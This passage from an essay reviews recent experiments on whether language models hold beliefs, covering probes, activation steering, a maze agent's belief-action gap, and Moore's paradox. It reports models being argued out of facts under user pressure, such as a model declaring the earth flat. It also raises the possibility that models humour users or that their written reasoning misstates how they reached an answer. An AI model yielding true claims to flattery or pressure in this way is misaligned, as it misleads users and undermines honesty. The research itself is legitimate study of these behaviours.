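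bathroom: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

kitchen: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2.

If the agent puts the trap in the kitchen, its belief-action gap is 8 − 2 = 6. If it chooses the bathroom, the gap is 0, even if the mouse turns out to be in the kitchen, because the agent made the best choice given its information. Knowing where the mouse was would raise the expected value from 8 to 10. Okcu and colleagues measure that difference of 2 separately because it results from uncertainty, not inconsistency.

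The real agent was gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, which had to find a key in a small maze, unlock a door and reach a goal. Over 3,194 moves, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to choose at once and 0.268 when it could reason first. Reasoning didn't give the model a clearer picture of the maze that the probes could detect. For positions that were not in their training data, the probes identified the agent's exact square 34.8 per cent of the time before reasoning and only 13.1 per cent after it.

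The weak point is the estimate of what the agent valued, which Okcu and colleagues inferred from its moves. Before the agent reasoned, their estimate predicted only 29.2 per cent of new moves, with four directions to choose from, so some of the gap may come from errors in the estimate. Three of their examples don't depend on it. In each, the model correctly reported a wall in a certain direction and then chose to go that way. But it made the report in answer to a separate question, so it may have used the information only when asked for it.

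Okcu and colleagues also use the word "commitment", but they mean settling on an action. They count an agent as committed from the earliest point in its reasoning after which its preferred move no longer changes, typically about halfway through. This is closer to Price's driver choosing a road than to assenting to a proposition. The experiment also supports distinguishing the two, since only 14 of the 682 changes in the preferred move came with a change in whether the model's reports about its surroundings were correct.

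### When models use what probes find

Herrmann and Levinstein require a belief-like state to be accurate, coherent, uniform and used by the model. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested for all four. They found that large models separated truths from falsehoods well and that a probe trained on varied data worked across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. Pushing the activations in a direction identified by a probe reliably changed what the models did, so the models were apparently using the information. Results were especially good for single *attention heads*, the components that select which earlier parts of a text to draw on. Mendozza and Søgaard think the results support attributing attitudes such as belief to the models, at least on an undemanding functional theory.

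*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) reports that models tend to take back an answer when their activations represent it as incorrect, even if it is correct. Pushing the activations towards "correct" made models stand by their answers, and pushing them the other way made models retract much more often. The state these activations represent is a good candidate for commitment in the functional sense, because it affects whether a model stands by what it has said, independently of the facts.

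Other experiments had the opposite result. Okcu and colleagues tried to redirect their agent with a pattern of activations associated with a particular move, and succeeded in 3.6 per cent of cases, exactly as often as with a random pattern. But when they added a sentence to the reasoning saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model nearly always switched unless it was already very sure. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports that the activations of OLMo-2-1B contained the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states of a random process, but that replacing those activations made no difference to the model's predictions.

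### Talking a model out of a round earth

Some beliefs support so many others that people rarely give them up. Someone who stopped believing that the earth is round would have to rethink time zones, navigation and most of astronomy. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested whether models resist giving up such beliefs. In 20-turn conversations, they tried to argue models out of five propositions, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that people landed on the moon. They tested eight models from October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026, with five conversations for each proposition.

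All the models gave way under some kind of pressure. Some of the older ones gave in to appeals to friendship. When a user asked DeepSeek Reasoner to be vulnerable and take a risk, it answered that the earth was flat. The newer models mostly resisted this sort of pressure but could be swayed by philosophical arguments. Once a model had agreed that its confidence in a fact came only from patterns in its training data, the user could lead it to agree that it didn't really know the fact, and then to withdraw the claim.

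Sokol and colleagues set a low bar for giving way, since a model only had to endorse the falsehood or suspend judgment in one conversation out of five. They also didn't try the same conversations on people. Many philosophy students have agreed at the end of a seminar that they don't know whether they have hands, and then gone on using them as usual. Hume similarly described leaving his sceptical doubts behind when he played backgammon. Sokol and colleagues find it telling that no model, at the point of giving way, took the obvious alternative of admitting that it couldn't answer the argument while continuing to believe that the earth is round.

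The models might also have been humouring the user. Sokol and colleagues excluded answers that were openly hypothetical, but a model can play along without saying so. They suggest checking whether a model's internal representation of the proposition changes when it gives way. If it changed as little as it did in the models that played Darwin, the model would have said that the earth was flat while still representing it as round. It would still be unclear whether the model was committed to the earth being round, because a belief normally affects what someone says and infers, and this representation would have affected neither for the rest of the conversation.

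### "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is"

In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that it is absurd to say "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did". The two halves don't contradict each other, since people often fail to believe things that are true, and it wouldn't be odd to say the same of someone else. Moore explained that anyone who asserts something implies that they believe it, so the speaker denies in the second half what they implied in the first. The absurdity therefore comes from asserting the sentence, not from its content. A student could read the first half aloud from a worksheet and add the second as her own comment without absurdity.

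In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether 12 language models understand this. They told the models about a speaker named Robin, who says things like "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", and asked whether what she said made sense. Overall, the models accepted such sentences less often than ordinary ones but more often than outright contradictions, as people do. When the story had Robin reading from a worksheet, acceptance rose by 53 percentage points on average if the models reasoned before answering and by 40 if they didn't. The worksheet made much less difference to ordinary sentences, and little to "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", whose first half Robin wasn't reading. So the models were responding to whether she was asserting the words.

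To find out how the models reached these judgments, Zheng and colleagues gave each model two tasks. In the first, it had to say which sentences Robin was likely to utter in a given situation. In the second, it was given a sentence she had uttered and had to say which situations she might be in. A listener who interprets speech by considering what a speaker would say should give matching answers, but most of the models didn't. Suppose Robin has seen the engineers' evidence that a glass walkway is safe, and still can't believe it. In the first task, most models predicted that she would say it isn't safe, and ruled out "It is safe, but I don't believe that it is". In the second, the same models judged that someone who said "It is safe, but I don't believe that it is" might well be in that situation. Having the models reason before answering made such mismatches more common.

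The models' written reasoning suggests another way they could reach the answer. Claude Haiku 5.5 and the Qwen models mentioned Moore in more than 89 per cent of their reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and apply a remembered rule. That is plausible, although, as they acknowledge, written reasoning doesn't always show how a model arrived at an answer. They also gave the paired tasks only to models. People who have never heard of Moore might be inconsistent too, since it's hard to say what you would tell others about a bridge you can't bring yourself to trust.

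A model could make all of these judgments about Robin's assertions correctly without asserting anything itself. An anthropologist can know what a marriage vow commits a couple to, and can recite the vow in a lecture without marrying anyone. To find out whether a model's own "It is raining" commits it to anything, we need evidence like that from the Darwin experiment, where researchers challenged the model on what it had said and observed what it did next.

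### Commitment and experience

These experiments bear directly on commitment as functional theories understand it. Whether a model only repeats a claim, or also uses it in its work and maintains it when challenged, depends on how the model acquired the claim. The same model can also show firm commitment to a claim on one test and hardly any on another, so there may often be no plain answer to whether it believes the claim.

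None of the experiments measured experience, and the researchers use the word "belief" cautiously. Okcu and colleagues say that their terms describe behaviour and internal states, and that nobody should take them as evidence of subjective experience. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand for probe scores together with how a model behaves when challenged. A truth probe's score is a number that a researcher calculates from the activations, as one might from a brain scan, and it would be the same whether or not those activations came with a feeling. A high score therefore isn't what Cohen meant by feeling that something is true.

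Searle and Smithies tie belief to consciousness, so they could accept that a model defends its claims, reasons from them and bets on them consistently, and still say that it believes nothing, as they would of a zombie. Nor do the models' failures show that they lack experiences. A frightened witness who agrees to whatever the lawyer suggests has experiences throughout, and so would a conscious model that gave way about the shape of the earth.
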